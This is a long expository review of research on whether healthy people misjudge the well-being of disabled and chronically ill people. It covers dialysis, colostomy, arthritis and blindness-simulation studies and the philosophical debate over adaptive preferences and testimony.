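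Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the sample could have been unusually happy. To check, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to most of those who refused, and the people who answered it rated their average mood at 0.74, about the same as the participants did. This suggests that refusals didn't skew the sample, but the check didn't cover patients who had died or those whom the researchers had excluded, including patients with dementia.

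### Whether patients use the scale differently

Scale recalibration is a change in what a person means by a given score, without a matching change in well-being. It happens in ratings of health. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, cite an experiment in which older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the researchers gave no age, participants apparently assumed their own. A wheelchair user might likewise take 10 out of 10 to mean the best life available to someone in a wheelchair.

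Recalibration is easy to confuse with a change in values. A woman who can no longer play sport may come to care less about sport and more about religion, and her life may really go better as a result. Researchers often call both "response shift", but Lacey and colleagues want to distinguish them because recalibration is a measurement error, while a change in values may be real adaptation.

Baron and colleagues tested for recalibration by giving people more precise reference points for their ratings. This should have reduced the difference between people with and without a disorder if vague scales had caused it. The difference was, if anything, larger, as it had been with the separate attributes.

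Lacey and colleagues used rankings instead. Their participants were 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither, all from an internet panel. Each rated 25 conditions from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The list ran from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included a bad marriage and a long commute as well as the two diseases. Someone who merely uses higher numbers will raise every score but leave the order unchanged. If an outsider gives lung disease 50 and migraines 45, a patient with the same opinions and a more generous scale might give them 60 and 55, but lung disease would still rank just above migraines.

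The order did change. Lung patients and diabetes patients each ranked their own disease higher than people without it did, but neither group ranked the other's disease higher than healthy people did. Average scores across all 25 conditions were the same in all three groups. Recalibration cannot easily explain this pattern.

However, the rankings can't distinguish better knowledge from wishful thinking, because patients who felt defensive about their own disease would also move it up the list. People also ranked descriptions of diseases rather than their own lives, so they may still have recalibrated when they rated their own lives at the end of the survey. Having just scored 25 conditions on the same scale presumably made that less likely.

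### Whether the two groups picture the same condition

An outsider who hears "lung disease" may picture someone attached to an oxygen tank, while the typical patient in a survey only gets breathless on the stairs. Each could then be right about the condition they have in mind. The risk of this mismatch is greatest when a label covers a wide range of severity, as with the locked-in patients Bruno and colleagues surveyed, many of whom had regained some speech or movement.

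Lacey and colleagues reduced this problem by describing each condition in a sentence or more. The lung patient they described becomes short of breath after two blocks of brisk walking or one flight of stairs. The researchers then asked patients whether their own condition was better or worse than the one described, or about the same. The table compares outsiders' ratings with those of the patients who answered "about the same".

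| Rating (0 to 100) | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| People with neither disease rating the description | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| Patients who matched the description rating their own lives | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| People with neither disease rating their own lives | 82.7 | 82.7 |

Gaps of 18 and 12 points remain even though severity is about the same, so differences in severity can't be the main explanation here. The figures also put the expected and reported losses on the same scale, which the national surveys could not do. For both diseases, outsiders expected a loss nearly three times as large as the difference between patients' and healthy people's ratings of their own lives. Some of that difference may not be due to the disease, because the patients were older and less likely to have been to college.

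But these comparisons set a rating of a description against a rating of a life, and for lung disease that difference matters a great deal. Judging from the test statistics, lung patients rated the description of their own disease at roughly 58, only about three points higher than outsiders did. Yet patients whose illness matched the description rated their own lives at 72. Most of the 18-point gap is therefore between the patients' own two ratings. Even people who live with the disease gave it a low score when they were shown only a sentence about breathlessness. That looks like the focusing illusion affecting patients too, although some may have thought the question was about how bad the disease is. For diabetes, patients rated the description about ten points higher than outsiders did, so most of that gap is a real disagreement between the two groups.

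The description in the dialysis study was fair by the same check. Patients who imagined living the life it described estimated their mood at 0.63, almost exactly what they gave for their own typical week. The healthy people's pessimism therefore came from their own assumptions about that life.

Baron and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups' ratings varied a good deal across disorders and sometimes reversed, so that people who had a disorder rated it as more severe than others did. *It must be awful for them* (2006) adds that raters' own health affects how they distinguish between milder and more severe conditions. An explanation that works for dialysis may therefore not work for arthritis.

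### Former colostomy patients

If outsiders go wrong only because they have never had the condition, people who have had it and recovered should agree with current patients. Colostomy can be used to test this because surgeons can sometimes reverse it. In a colostomy, a surgeon makes an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. For *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, 100 of whom had had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public online. They used the time trade-off, which in effect asks people how much of their lives they would give up to avoid living with a colostomy.

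Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about the same as the public did, so having lived with a colostomy is not enough by itself to make people value it as current patients do.

One explanation is faulty memory. Former patients may remember the operation and the unpleasant first weeks better than the months in which they got used to the bag. The dialysis study makes this plausible, because even current patients did not notice how much they had adapted.

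Former patients may answer differently from current patients because their standpoint has changed, even if they remember accurately. Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture to health economists that when members of the public make trade-offs about a condition such as blindness, their answers measure fear. Unlike a current patient, a former patient has normal bowel function to lose, so the two could agree entirely about what daily life with a colostomy is like and still give different answers. Trade-offs also reflect more than everyday mood. Dolan notes in *Thinking about it* that people will often give up a lot of life expectancy to be rid of conditions they seem largely to adapt to.

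Or perhaps the current patients are wrong. Having to live with the bag gives them a reason to think well of it, and that reason disappears after the reversal. If so, former patients are the better witnesses, and the public was right. The dialysis results are evidence against this, since those patients' overall reports agreed with their recorded moods, but those results concern another illness and a different kind of question.

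Finally, former and current patients may have had different experiences. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed people with permanent and potentially reversible colostomies for six months, starting a week after the operation. Only those with permanent colostomies adapted. Former patients must have had the reversible kind, so they may correctly remember a time that was worse than what most current patients go through. This explanation has the most direct evidence of the four. If it is right, former patients describe their own past reliably, but their reports are a poor guide to life with a permanent colostomy.

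### Koch and Ubel on what the experiments prove

In February 2005 the American Medical Association's ethics journal printed an exchange between Tom Koch, the critic of the word "paradox", and Ubel. Koch (2005), in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers*, attacked two papers, one by Ubel's group on the focusing illusion and one by Paul Menzel and colleagues on how patients adapt. Koch did not dispute that healthy people misjudge disabled lives, but thought it was a mistake to ask them. Koch argued that nobody can work out how well a life goes from a physical description, because it also depends on income, family, work and whether the pavements have curb cuts. On this view, the gap between patients and public is a flaw built into the questionnaire that refining the questions will not remove. Menzel's paper listed eight ways people adapt, and Koch replied that a prediction would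 have to specify which of them a given person will use, which no QALY can do.

Ubel (2005), in *Thoughts on Koch's Postulates*, took the experiments to show that patients are largely happy. Ubel admitted that self-reports have flaws. For example, people with Parkinson's disease answer differently depending on whether researchers approach them as patients or as members of the public, and dialysis patients overestimate how often they have extremely good or bad moods. But patients still appeared largely happy after corrections for such errors. When Ubel presented these results at a departmental meeting, a senior colleague exclaimed that they showed "just how deep these people's denial runs". Ubel also argued that measurement is necessary because without numbers nobody can tell whether a treatment helps or is worth its cost.

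Koch's objection fits the lung disease results, where even patients gave low ratings to a bare description. It fits the dialysis results less well, because patients readily recognised their own lives in that description. This suggests that a description can be adequate and that healthy readers lack knowledge of what happens over time. Ubel was overstating when he said that patients report happiness "equivalent" to that of healthy people, since his own group's later survey with Lacey found that patients rated their quality of life lower.

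Ubel also described an experience that complicates the optimistic view. An injury to both arms kept Ubel from playing the piano for six to nine months. Ubel read and listened to music instead and was no less happy, yet found that learning a Liszt sonata after recovering was a real improvement. Most of Ubel's patients likewise want their health back, however contented they are. So the finding that moods recover does not show that nothing was lost. Whether contentment after such a loss settles how well a life is going is a philosophical question.

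### How much of the gap each cause explains

In the dialysis study, the patients' recorded mood (0.70) was 1.08 points higher than the mood that healthy people imagined (−0.38). The study allows a rough division of this gap among possible explanations.

| Possible cause | Points of the gap | If true, are outsiders wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients remember their moods as better than they were | about 0 | no |
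| The description is bleaker than patients' lives | about 0 | no |
| Healthy people underestimate moods in general | 0.16 to 0.23 | yes |
| Neglect of adaptation or the focusing illusion | most of the remaining 0.85 to 0.92 | yes |
| Scale recalibration | an unknown part of the same remainder | not to that extent |

The third row assumes that healthy people underrate an imagined week as much as they underrated their own. Recalibration probably accounts for little of the remainder, given the ranking results, but Lacey and colleagues studied other diseases and used a different scale. Neglect of adaptation and the focusing illusion both imply that outsiders misjudge patients' mood, but they are harder to tell apart, because a person who thinks only about the machine and the needles will also forget that people get used to them. Riis and colleagues favour neglect of adaptation, partly because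 of Baron's results, while the low ratings that lung patients gave to their own disease point towards focusing.

The colostomy results can't be divided in a similar way, because a low trade-off value could come from a mistaken prediction or from fear of losing one's health, which isn't necessarily an error.

Mood on dialysis is a better case for the correction index, because the study has figures for insiders and outsiders on the same scale. But the healthy people were imagining themselves on dialysis, not predicting how patients feel. Participants in Baron's experiments thought a disorder would affect them less than it would affect other people, so the healthy people's predictions for actual patients might have been even lower than −0.38.

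## Whether hearing from disabled people corrects human outsiders

The healthy people in the dialysis study badly misjudged patients' moods, but nobody had told them how patients feel. In other experiments, researchers gave outsiders ratings or recordings from patients, asked them to think about how people adapt, or blindfolded them, and then measured the effect on their judgments. These results are a human baseline for a model's correction index.

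### Strangers' reports of brief experiences

People can forecast how they will feel about an experience by adopting the report of someone already having it. Psychologists call this surrogation, and the person who gives the report a surrogate. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested it on students with a five-minute speed date (25 participants) and an evaluation by a peer (88 participants). Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some had seen the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, each woman then received the other piece of information, so they all had the same information when the date began. The women who had relied on a stranger's report made errors about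 half as large as those who had relied on the profile.

Three quarters of participants thought the profile would have given them the better prediction. According to Time magazine, people still preferred their own predictions even after learning how poor these tend to be.

One weakness of the dating experiment is that every woman saw the stranger's verdict before meeting the man. A favorable verdict may have put her in the mood to enjoy herself, which would make the verdict look like a better guide than it was. The sample was also very small.

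The result carries over to disability only in part. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert argues that surrogation works because people's rankings of human experiences overlap almost completely, and accepts that it works poorly where emotional responses vary widely. Responses to severe disability do vary widely. More than a quarter of the locked-in patients in the French survey rated their well-being below zero, so an outsider who met only one patient could easily have misjudged the rest. An average of many patients' reports is a safer guide than a single report. A five-minute date also leaves no time for adaptation, and researchers can't assign people to a disability to find out whose forecast was right.

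Gilbert's participants did best when they knew nothing about the event except how someone else had felt. A patient can't be in that position, because nobody can tell them how happy people with kidney failure are without mentioning kidney failure.

### Patients' ratings alongside a description

Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, tested how people predict their own happiness when they have both a description of an illness and reports from people living with it. They asked 639 people, nearly all British university students, to imagine a doctor telling them they had a chronic illness, and to predict how happy they would be after a year on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney failure and dialysis. Others read the same description and learned that ten people who had lived with the disease for at least a year reported an average happiness of 6.5, a real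 figure from an earlier study. A third group learned only the average and that it came from people with "a medical condition".

In the table, the outsiders' estimate is their prediction from the description alone, and the insiders' report is the patients' 6.5. The table leaves out 48 respondents who had kidney disease or were close to someone who did.

| What the students read | Predicted happiness (1 to 9) | Correction index |
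|---|---|---|
| Description only | 3.83 | 0 |
| Description and patients' average | 4.36 | 0.20 |
| Patients' average only | 5.69 | 0.70 |

The students rated their current happiness at 6.8, slightly above the patients' average. Yet learning that average closed only a fifth of the gap when the students could also picture the tubes and the machine. The 0.70 is harder to interpret because "a medical condition" could be much milder than kidney failure, and students might have predicted a fairly happy life with it even without being told the patients' average.

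The students may also have had some reason to expect to be less happy than the patients. They were 21 on average, presumably far younger than most people on dialysis, and might have had more to lose. And an average based on ten people is a rough standard for judging accuracy.

People can also ignore such information when they judge others. In *Empathic forecasting*, Pollmann and Finkenauer found that people overestimate how much an emotional event affects friends and strangers, even when they have other sources of information.

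### Exercises in thinking about adaptation

If outsiders forget that people adapt, a reminder might correct them without any testimony. In *Disability and sunshine*, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) had people think about an upsetting event in their own past and how their feelings about it had changed. Afterwards they gave paraplegia higher quality-of-life ratings. Exercises meant to counter the focusing illusion had little effect. Ubel and colleagues concluded that outsiders misjudge disabled people's quality of life mainly because they don't foresee adaptation.

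That conclusion may be too quick, because exercises against the focusing illusion do work in other settings. When Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2000) had college football fans think about the other things that would occupy them after a match, the fans overestimated the result's effect on their happiness by less. But losing a match doesn't change lunch or a seminar the next day, whereas paraplegia can make it harder to get to both. Someone who imagines a typical day with paraplegia may therefore think of new obstacles at each step and end up no more optimistic.

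Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel tried a similar adaptation exercise in a 2005 online survey of 359 people. They used the person trade-off, in which respondents say how many people in one state of health a programme would have to save to be as worthwhile as one that saves a given number in another. Half of the respondents first thought about their own ability to adapt to bad events in general and to paraplegia. The exercise raised the value people placed on saving those with paraplegia relative to saving healthy people.

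Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008) then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, in which 1,117 members of an American internet panel valued four conditions, including paraplegia and a colostomy. This time the values came from the time trade-off and the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. The experiment found no effect of the exercise on these values. People who thought a condition would be less upsetting in the long run did value it more highly, but this correlation doesn't show that the belief raised the value.

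Damschroder and colleagues suggest that the exercise changes what people think an illness would feel like, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. This fits Kahneman's view that such trade-offs measure fear. If so, an outsider could accept everything disabled people say about their daily lives and still give the same answer when a health economist asks what they would give up to avoid a disability.

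### Recordings of patients

In *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010) let members of the public hear from patients. They interviewed 200 people at home in two South Yorkshire towns about mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis. The description of the severe state included extreme pain and being unable to climb five steps. Respondents answered time trade-off questions based on 25 years with the condition instead of the usual ten.

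Half of the respondents valued the three states, listened to three recordings and valued the states again. In the first recording, a woman described hiding her pain from her family and taking five minutes to get out of a chair. Another patient had taken up swimming and now swam five mornings a week. A third had decided to live with arthritis instead of fighting it. Respondents discussed each recording with the interviewer. The other half heard the recordings before valuing the states.

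| Arthritis | Before the recordings | After the recordings | Other half, recordings first | Patients' own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

For severe arthritis, a value of 0.25 means that people considered about six healthy years as good as 25 years with the disease. After the recordings, that number rose to ten and a half, while the patients' value implies sixteen and a half. People's value rose by 0.17, and it had started 0.41 below the patients' value, so the correction index is about 0.4.

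However, people who answer the same question twice, with a moving story in between, may feel that the interviewer expects a different answer. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues checked for this by comparing the first group's second answers with the first answers of the other group, who had heard the recordings at the start. They found no significant difference. A more direct check is to compare the first answers of both groups, since nobody had an earlier answer to revise. For severe arthritis the difference is then 0.11 instead of 0.17, which gives an index of about 0.27. Answers varied so much that the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.04 to 0.26. The recordings may well have helped, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the before-and-after figures. It also conflicts less with the null result of 2008.

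Even this comparison is confounded. The researchers did not tell the first group that the states were arthritis until the recordings began, and people may value a state differently once they know its name.

Another problem is that the public's value for the mild state already matched the patients', and the recordings raised it above theirs. So the recordings seem to have made people more favourable to arthritis in general, whether or not they had been too pessimistic about it. This may be because the recordings came from a website that supports and informs patients, and the researchers acknowledge that its material may lean towards the positive.

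The group that began with the recordings later saw the patients' average values next to their own. Their value for severe arthritis then rose from 0.36 to 0.42, a fifth of the remaining distance to the patients' 0.66, and their value for mild arthritis fell from 0.87 to 0.84, towards the patients' 0.81. Only the change for severe arthritis was statistically significant, but both values moved towards the patients', which had not happened after the stories.

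Younger and healthier people raised their values most. People with arthritis raised theirs less, and they made up 26 of the 100 people in the first group, so a sample of only outsiders might have raised their values more. Both sets of valuations took place in one interview, which lasted about 47 minutes on average, so the results don't show how long the change lasts.

In *Sick but satisfied*, Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013) used time trade-off questions that describe a state of health together with an insider's level of satisfaction with life or health. Respondents then don't have to infer from a story how satisfied a person in that state might be.

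### Blindfolds, wheelchairs and contact

Teachers and charities often have people simulate a disability for a few minutes, hoping to teach them what disabled people know. In *The Perils of Playing Blind*, Silverman describes two experiments, run with Gwinn and Van Boven, that tested this. Some college students, chosen at random, wore a blindfold for about half an hour while they poured water, sorted coins and found their way around a building. Others did the same tasks with their eyes open, watched a video of the simulation or only heard about it. All the students then compared the average blind person with the average sighted person.

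Across the two experiments, 52% of the blindfolded students rated blind people as less able to live independently in their own home, compared with 32% of the other students. The blindfolded students also rated blind people lower overall on a list of abilities that included working as a chef or a schoolteacher. The differences were 0.55 and 0.38 standard deviations, which are moderate effects for a half-hour laboratory session.

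The blindfold also made the students gloomier about blind people's feelings. Silverman, who has been blind since birth, reported the results in *The Impact of Disability Simulations* (2017), a talk to parents of blind children. The blindfolded students thought blind people felt more fear, loneliness and confusion from day to day, which were the emotions the students had just felt themselves. The students also drew graphs of how limiting blindness would be over the first three years. Nearly everyone rated it 9 or 10 out of 10 at the start, but the blindfolded students expected the limitation to ease more slowly.

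These experiments did not measure how well blind people do at these jobs, so they can't show which group of students was closer to the truth. But half an hour of spilling water without training is poor evidence of how well people do after years of learning. Silverman cites a survey of 500 blind adults whose average life satisfaction was well above the middle of the scale.

Other simulations have had mixed effects. In *Crip for a Day*, students simulated disabilities in two experiments. Afterwards, they felt warmer towards disabled people but more helpless themselves, and their attitudes to interacting with disabled people did not improve. In the second experiment, in which 50 students simulated low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia, they also expressed more pity.

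Clore and Jeffery (1972) found that students who had spent 25 minutes crossing their campus in a wheelchair were still more willing four months later to volunteer to help a disabled person. Rehabilitation professionals have also expressed more empathy after a simulation. But people can want to help someone while thinking that person's life is miserable, and simulations may mainly strengthen both the desire to help and that belief. A 2007 review of the more rigorous studies found mostly no effect.

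Silverman recommends teaching sighted people the skills that blind people use, and having them meet blind people as equals. In one experiment, students and blind people played goalball, a sport designed for blind players, with everyone blindfolded. This and similar exercises, such as wheelchair racing, improved attitudes more than a lecture did. The comparison can't separate the effect of meeting disabled people from that of playing an enjoyable game, and improved attitudes don't necessarily make estimates of quality of life more accurate. Contact alone may do little for such estimates, since the American doctors who had a disability or a disabled relative were no more optimistic than their colleagues.

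### Evidence or exception

Listeners could discount testimony because they think the speakers are unusual, or because they think that they themselves are. Walsh and Ayton ran four more studies that bear on this. They varied the average that patients supposedly reported, and invented a disease called piciloma so that nobody could know anything about it beforehand. Their results show how much weight people give to testimony:

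w = (change in prediction) / (change in reported average)

The weight would be 1 for a student who adopted the patients' average and 0 for one who ignored it.

| What the students read | Prediction after a low report | Prediction after a high report | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, with description | 3.36 (report of 2.5) | 4.36 (report of 6.5) | 0.25 |
| Piciloma, with description | 4.59 (report of 3) | 5.42 (report of 7) | 0.21 |
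| No description, 10 patients | 3.95 (report of 3) | 5.85 (report of 7) | 0.48 |
| No description, 1,000 patients | 4.01 (report of 3) | 5.97 (report of 7) | 0.49 |

People give testimony a weight of about a quarter when they also have a description, and about a half when they don't. The first weight is close to the index of 0.20 for kidney disease. The second suggests that the 0.70 was indeed too high, though the comparison is across separate samples of students.

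So the students did treat testimony as evidence, but reports from a thousand patients moved them no more than reports from ten. This suggests that they didn't discount the smaller sample as unrepresentative. They also discounted reports of low happiness. Most students who learned that patients' happiness averaged 3 expected to be happier than that themselves, so they were not simply refusing to believe that ill people can be happy.

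Walsh and Ayton think people believe they would react differently from others. That would explain why sample size made no difference, because a thousand strangers would seem no more like them than ten. But in the study with the low average of 2.5, students made much the same predictions for a partner or friend as for themselves. This counts slightly against the explanation, unless people also consider those close to them special.

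Distrust could also explain part of the discounting. A student who suspects that patients pretend to be happier than they are has no reason to trust a thousand of them more than ten. Walsh and Ayton didn't ask whether the students believed the figures, so we can't tell from their results how much of the discount comes from distrust and how much from feeling different.

A model is most fairly compared with people who have both a description and a report, because text about a disability usually contains both. A model with a correction index of about 0.2 for life with a serious illness would match students who were shown the patients' average. The arthritis recordings suggest a similar or somewhat higher figure, but for trade-offs instead of happiness.

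## Arguments over whether the self-reports should be believed

In Walsh and Ayton's experiments, students who had read about an illness gave little weight to patients' reports of how happy they were. This was a mistake if the reports are accurate, but sensible if the patients have talked themselves into being content. Surveys alone can't settle the question, because philosophers who agree about what disabled people say still disagree about what makes a life go well.

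Lives can depend on whether the self-reports are believed. Without treatment, infants with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease of the nerves that control the muscles, become almost completely paralysed and can survive only on a ventilator. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014), in *Disability, discrimination and death*, quote an editorial that put the cost of ventilation at $100,000 to $200,000 a year and the cost of each quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) at $900,000. The second figure is roughly $100,000 divided by a health-state value of 0.11, the lower quartile of values based on caregivers' reports. With the caregivers' average value of 0.36, each QALY would cost about $280,000, and with a value close to 1, little more than $100,000. Infants can't describe their lives, but in several studies, adults with locked-in syndrome, who are about as paralysed, have rated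 their quality of life within the normal range. Such ratings don't convert directly into health-state values, but anyone who believes them has reason to think 0.11 is too low.

### The case for discounting the reports

An adaptive preference is a preference or contentment that a person forms by settling for limited options. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains, philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the fox's new preference. Elster objects to how it formed, without reflection and only because the grapes were out of reach. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that the fox now prefers the worse option, going without grapes.

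The economist Amartya Sen, writing about poverty and the subjection of women, argued that people who have been poor all their lives may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. A satisfaction survey could then make them look nearly as well off as the rich, and a government that relied on it would see no reason to help them.

The same argument applies to disability. Someone who loved climbing and loses the use of her legs may stop wanting to climb, compare herself with other patients instead of her old friends, and get used to spending more time indoors. A few years later she rates her life 8 out of 10. She isn't lying, and her mood may be as good as ever, but a sceptic can say that her rating partly reflects lower expectations.

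Whether lowered expectations matter depends on what well-being is. According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains more good experiences than bad ones, so someone who becomes disabled is as well off as before if she enjoys her days as much. According to desire-fulfilment theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want, so she is as well off if she can satisfy her new desires as fully as her old ones. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. On these theories, giving up a goal doesn't make up for failing to reach it, though contentment may itself be one of the goods on the list.

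Data can do least to answer the sceptical argument made by the philosopher Dan Brock, that serious disabilities can cut people off from valuable activities and limit their control over their own lives, even if they adapt and feel content. Brock could accept that the dialysis patients recorded their moods accurately and still say that their lives had become worse. Some philosophers, including Sen, have even used the favourable reports to argue against subjective theories of well-being. They think a theory must be wrong if it implies that severely disabled people are as well off as anyone else. But this argument will convince only readers who are already sure that severely disabled people are worse off.

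Another doubt is whether the reports are sincere. Disabled people may exaggerate how well they are doing because they expect others to discount what they say, or to tell people not to pity them. They can also face pressure to understate how well they are doing, since people who apply for disability benefits have to emphasise what they can't do. The mood records from the dialysis study suggest that insincerity isn't the main explanation for the high ratings.

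### The case for believing them

The philosopher Ron Amundson, in *Disability, Ideology, and Quality of Life* (2005), called the assumption that disability makes people's lives worse the "Standard View" and accused biomedical ethics of a bias towards it. One sign of such a bias is that sceptics look for the error only in insiders' answers. Ubel's senior colleague, for example, attributed patients' happiness to denial. The colleague took high ratings as confirming their opinion of patients' lives and would presumably have taken low ratings the same way, so no answer the patients gave could have counted against it.

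Goering (2008), in *'You Say You're Happy, but…'*, recommends that bioethicists start with a presumption in favour of believing what disabled people say. Contrary evidence can overturn a presumption, but the sceptic has to produce that evidence.

Elizabeth Barnes makes a stronger accusation in *The Minority Body* (2016), a book about physical disability. She draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of Fricker's examples is the police disbelieving someone because he is black. Barnes argues that people who dismiss disabled people's favourable reports often commit this injustice. She also argues that the feeling that disability is obviously bad deserves little trust, because people once considered it common sense that being gay was worse than being straight,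 and they were wrong.

Barnes's accusation of prejudice is about the hearer's reasons, so it can't prove that the speaker is right. A prejudiced person may disbelieve something that happens to be false. But Barnes can show that prejudice is a bad reason for doubt, and that people with no better reason should stop doubting.

How much a listener should believe a self-report also depends on what the speaker is claiming. In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) imagines a deaf woman called Anita. If Anita says she is happy and values being deaf, she is far better placed to know than a stranger who imagines her life is a nightmare. If she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never had, and her experience is a weaker guide. If she says disabled people in general are no worse off than others, she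 is speaking for millions of people whose lives she doesn't know. Marsh thinks it would be unjust not to believe the claim about what she values, but that people can reasonably doubt the other two.

The dialysis patients illustrate Marsh's point about comparisons, because they apparently overestimated how much happier they would have been without kidney disease. That mistake made the disease look worse than it was, so doubting insiders' comparisons doesn't always support the pessimist's view. Such doubt also doesn't undermine most of the surveys, because a person who rates her satisfaction at 7 is describing her present life, which takes less knowledge than comparing it with a life she might have led.

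Anyone who adopts Goering's presumption has to extend it to unfavourable reports. Marsh quotes Eric Steinhart, who has depression and osteoarthritis and wrote that his disabilities "are not goods in any sense", even without social stigma. Marsh also quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who writes about osteogenesis imperfecta, a disorder that makes bones break easily, and insists that bones aren't supposed to crack under the weight of a laptop. Dollar denies that the disorder itself is good, though she doesn't deny that wisdom and love can come from living with it. Marsh complains that Barnes spends almost no time on such testimony. If even 5% or 10% of physically disabled people strongly dislike their disability because of what it does to their bodies, that could pull down the average for the whole group.

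### Whether the charge of adaptive preference assumes its conclusion

Barnes objects that Nussbaum's version is circular. To dismiss a blind woman's contentment as an adaptive preference, the sceptic must already know that being blind is worse than being sighted, which is the point in dispute. Barnes adds that the charge of adaptive preference would apply to far too many people. Men can't become pregnant, and most are content with that, but nobody concludes that their contentment is a delusion. Marsh thinks Barnes overstates the force of this second point.

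In their 2016 review of Barnes's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo agree that the sceptic can't assume that disability is bad. But they worry that if nobody may assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive, perhaps nobody may assume that they aren't, and then favourable testimony can't support either side.

The worry that believing disabled people's reports means assuming disability isn't bad seems exaggerated. People normally accept what others say about their own satisfaction without first proving that their circumstances are good, and believing a contented blind woman requires no special assumption about blindness. There is still some reason for caution, because most people make the best of what they can't change and may overrate their satisfaction as a result. But nondisabled people do this too, for example with unhappy marriages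 or failed careers. If both groups inflate their ratings by the same amount, the difference between them is still accurate. To explain away the favourable reports, a sceptic would have to show that disabled people inflate theirs more.

Elster's version can avoid the circularity, because it concerns only how a preference came about. Elster suggested a way to distinguish sour grapes from learning. A preference that reflects a lack of options should change back when the options return, while one that comes from experience should last. Researchers can test this without deciding whether disability is bad, at least when a condition is reversible. Former colostomy patients rate life with a colostomy about as low as the public does, which looks like evidence for sour grapes, but they probably had a worse time with it than patients whose colostomies were permanent.

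But Elster's version isn't enough to support the sceptics' conclusion. If the fox has really stopped wanting grapes, for whatever reason, he isn't frustrated, and his report that he is content is true. To conclude that his life is still going badly, the sceptic has to add that grapes are good for foxes whether or not they want them, which relies on Nussbaum's assumption.

A sceptic can defend that assumption with independent evidence in some cases. Constant pain is bad on nearly every theory of well-being, and so is an illness that kills people young when they want to live. If a woman says she wouldn't give up her severe chronic pain, the sceptic might reasonably ask whether she has merely resigned herself to it. Blindness is a harder case for the sceptic, as Nussbaum's own work shows. Early versions of her list of capabilities necessary for a flourishing life included the use of all five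 senses, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. She later replaced that item with being able to use the senses, imagine, think and reason, partly because many disabled people were evidently flourishing. A list revised for that reason could hardly have served as an independent check on their testimony.

So the charge can be fair against some people but not against disabled people as a group. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, reaches much the same conclusion about both the autonomy and well-being versions of the charge. He applies it to disability scholars as well as mainstream bioethicists who make sweeping claims about distorted self-assessments.

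*Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (Begon 2020) distinguishes the charge that a preference is a poor guide to a person's well-being from the charge that it is a poor guide to what justice requires. A wheelchair user might be content never to visit the town hall, and be right that her life is going well, while the council still owes her a ramp. Sen's worry about governments that rely on satisfaction surveys is largely of the second kind. It is a good reason not to set policy by satisfaction alone, but not a reason to think that satisfied people are mistaken about how well their lives are going.

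### What it would mean for a disability to be bad

Barnes calls disability a "mere difference", meaning that it is neutral in itself and that whether it makes a life better or worse depends on what else is in that life. Barnes accepts that disability can make life harder, and that some of its bad effects have nothing to do with society. But Barnes thinks that in a society without prejudice, with ideal accommodations for everyone, disability would not as a rule make people worse off.

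*The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (Campbell and Stramondo, 2017) examines four ways of understanding the common view that disability is typically bad. The last column of the table describes how far people's ratings of their own lives could test each one.

| How a disability might be bad | What this means | Whether self-ratings can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsically | It is bad in itself, whatever its effects | No, this is a philosophical question |
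| Instrumentally | It causes bad things or prevents good ones | Only with evidence about what caused the rating |
| Comparatively | The person would have been better off without it | Only with evidence about life without it |
| Overall | It makes the person's life as a whole a bad one | Yes, if ratings reflect well-being |

Campbell and Stramondo argue that the common view is false on all four readings. They think most disabilities are intrinsically neutral, but that their effects vary too much from person to person for any simple rule to hold. Suppose a disability made 40% of people worse off, 40% better off and 20% neither. Its average effect might be zero even though it affected the well-being of four people in five.

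Intrinsic neutrality is a weak claim, because philosophers doubt that many things are bad in themselves. Losing the use of one's legs would be intrinsically neutral even if it ruined the life of everyone it happened to, provided that the harm came from its effects. Doctors and patients care far more about how life with a disability compares with life without it. In their review of Barnes's book, Campbell and Stramondo concede that even in a society without prejudice, a disabled person would probably be worse off than a similar nondisabled person. The process of becoming disabled is often harmful, some conditions keep getting worse, and a few, such as infantile Tay-Sachs disease, involve great suffering.

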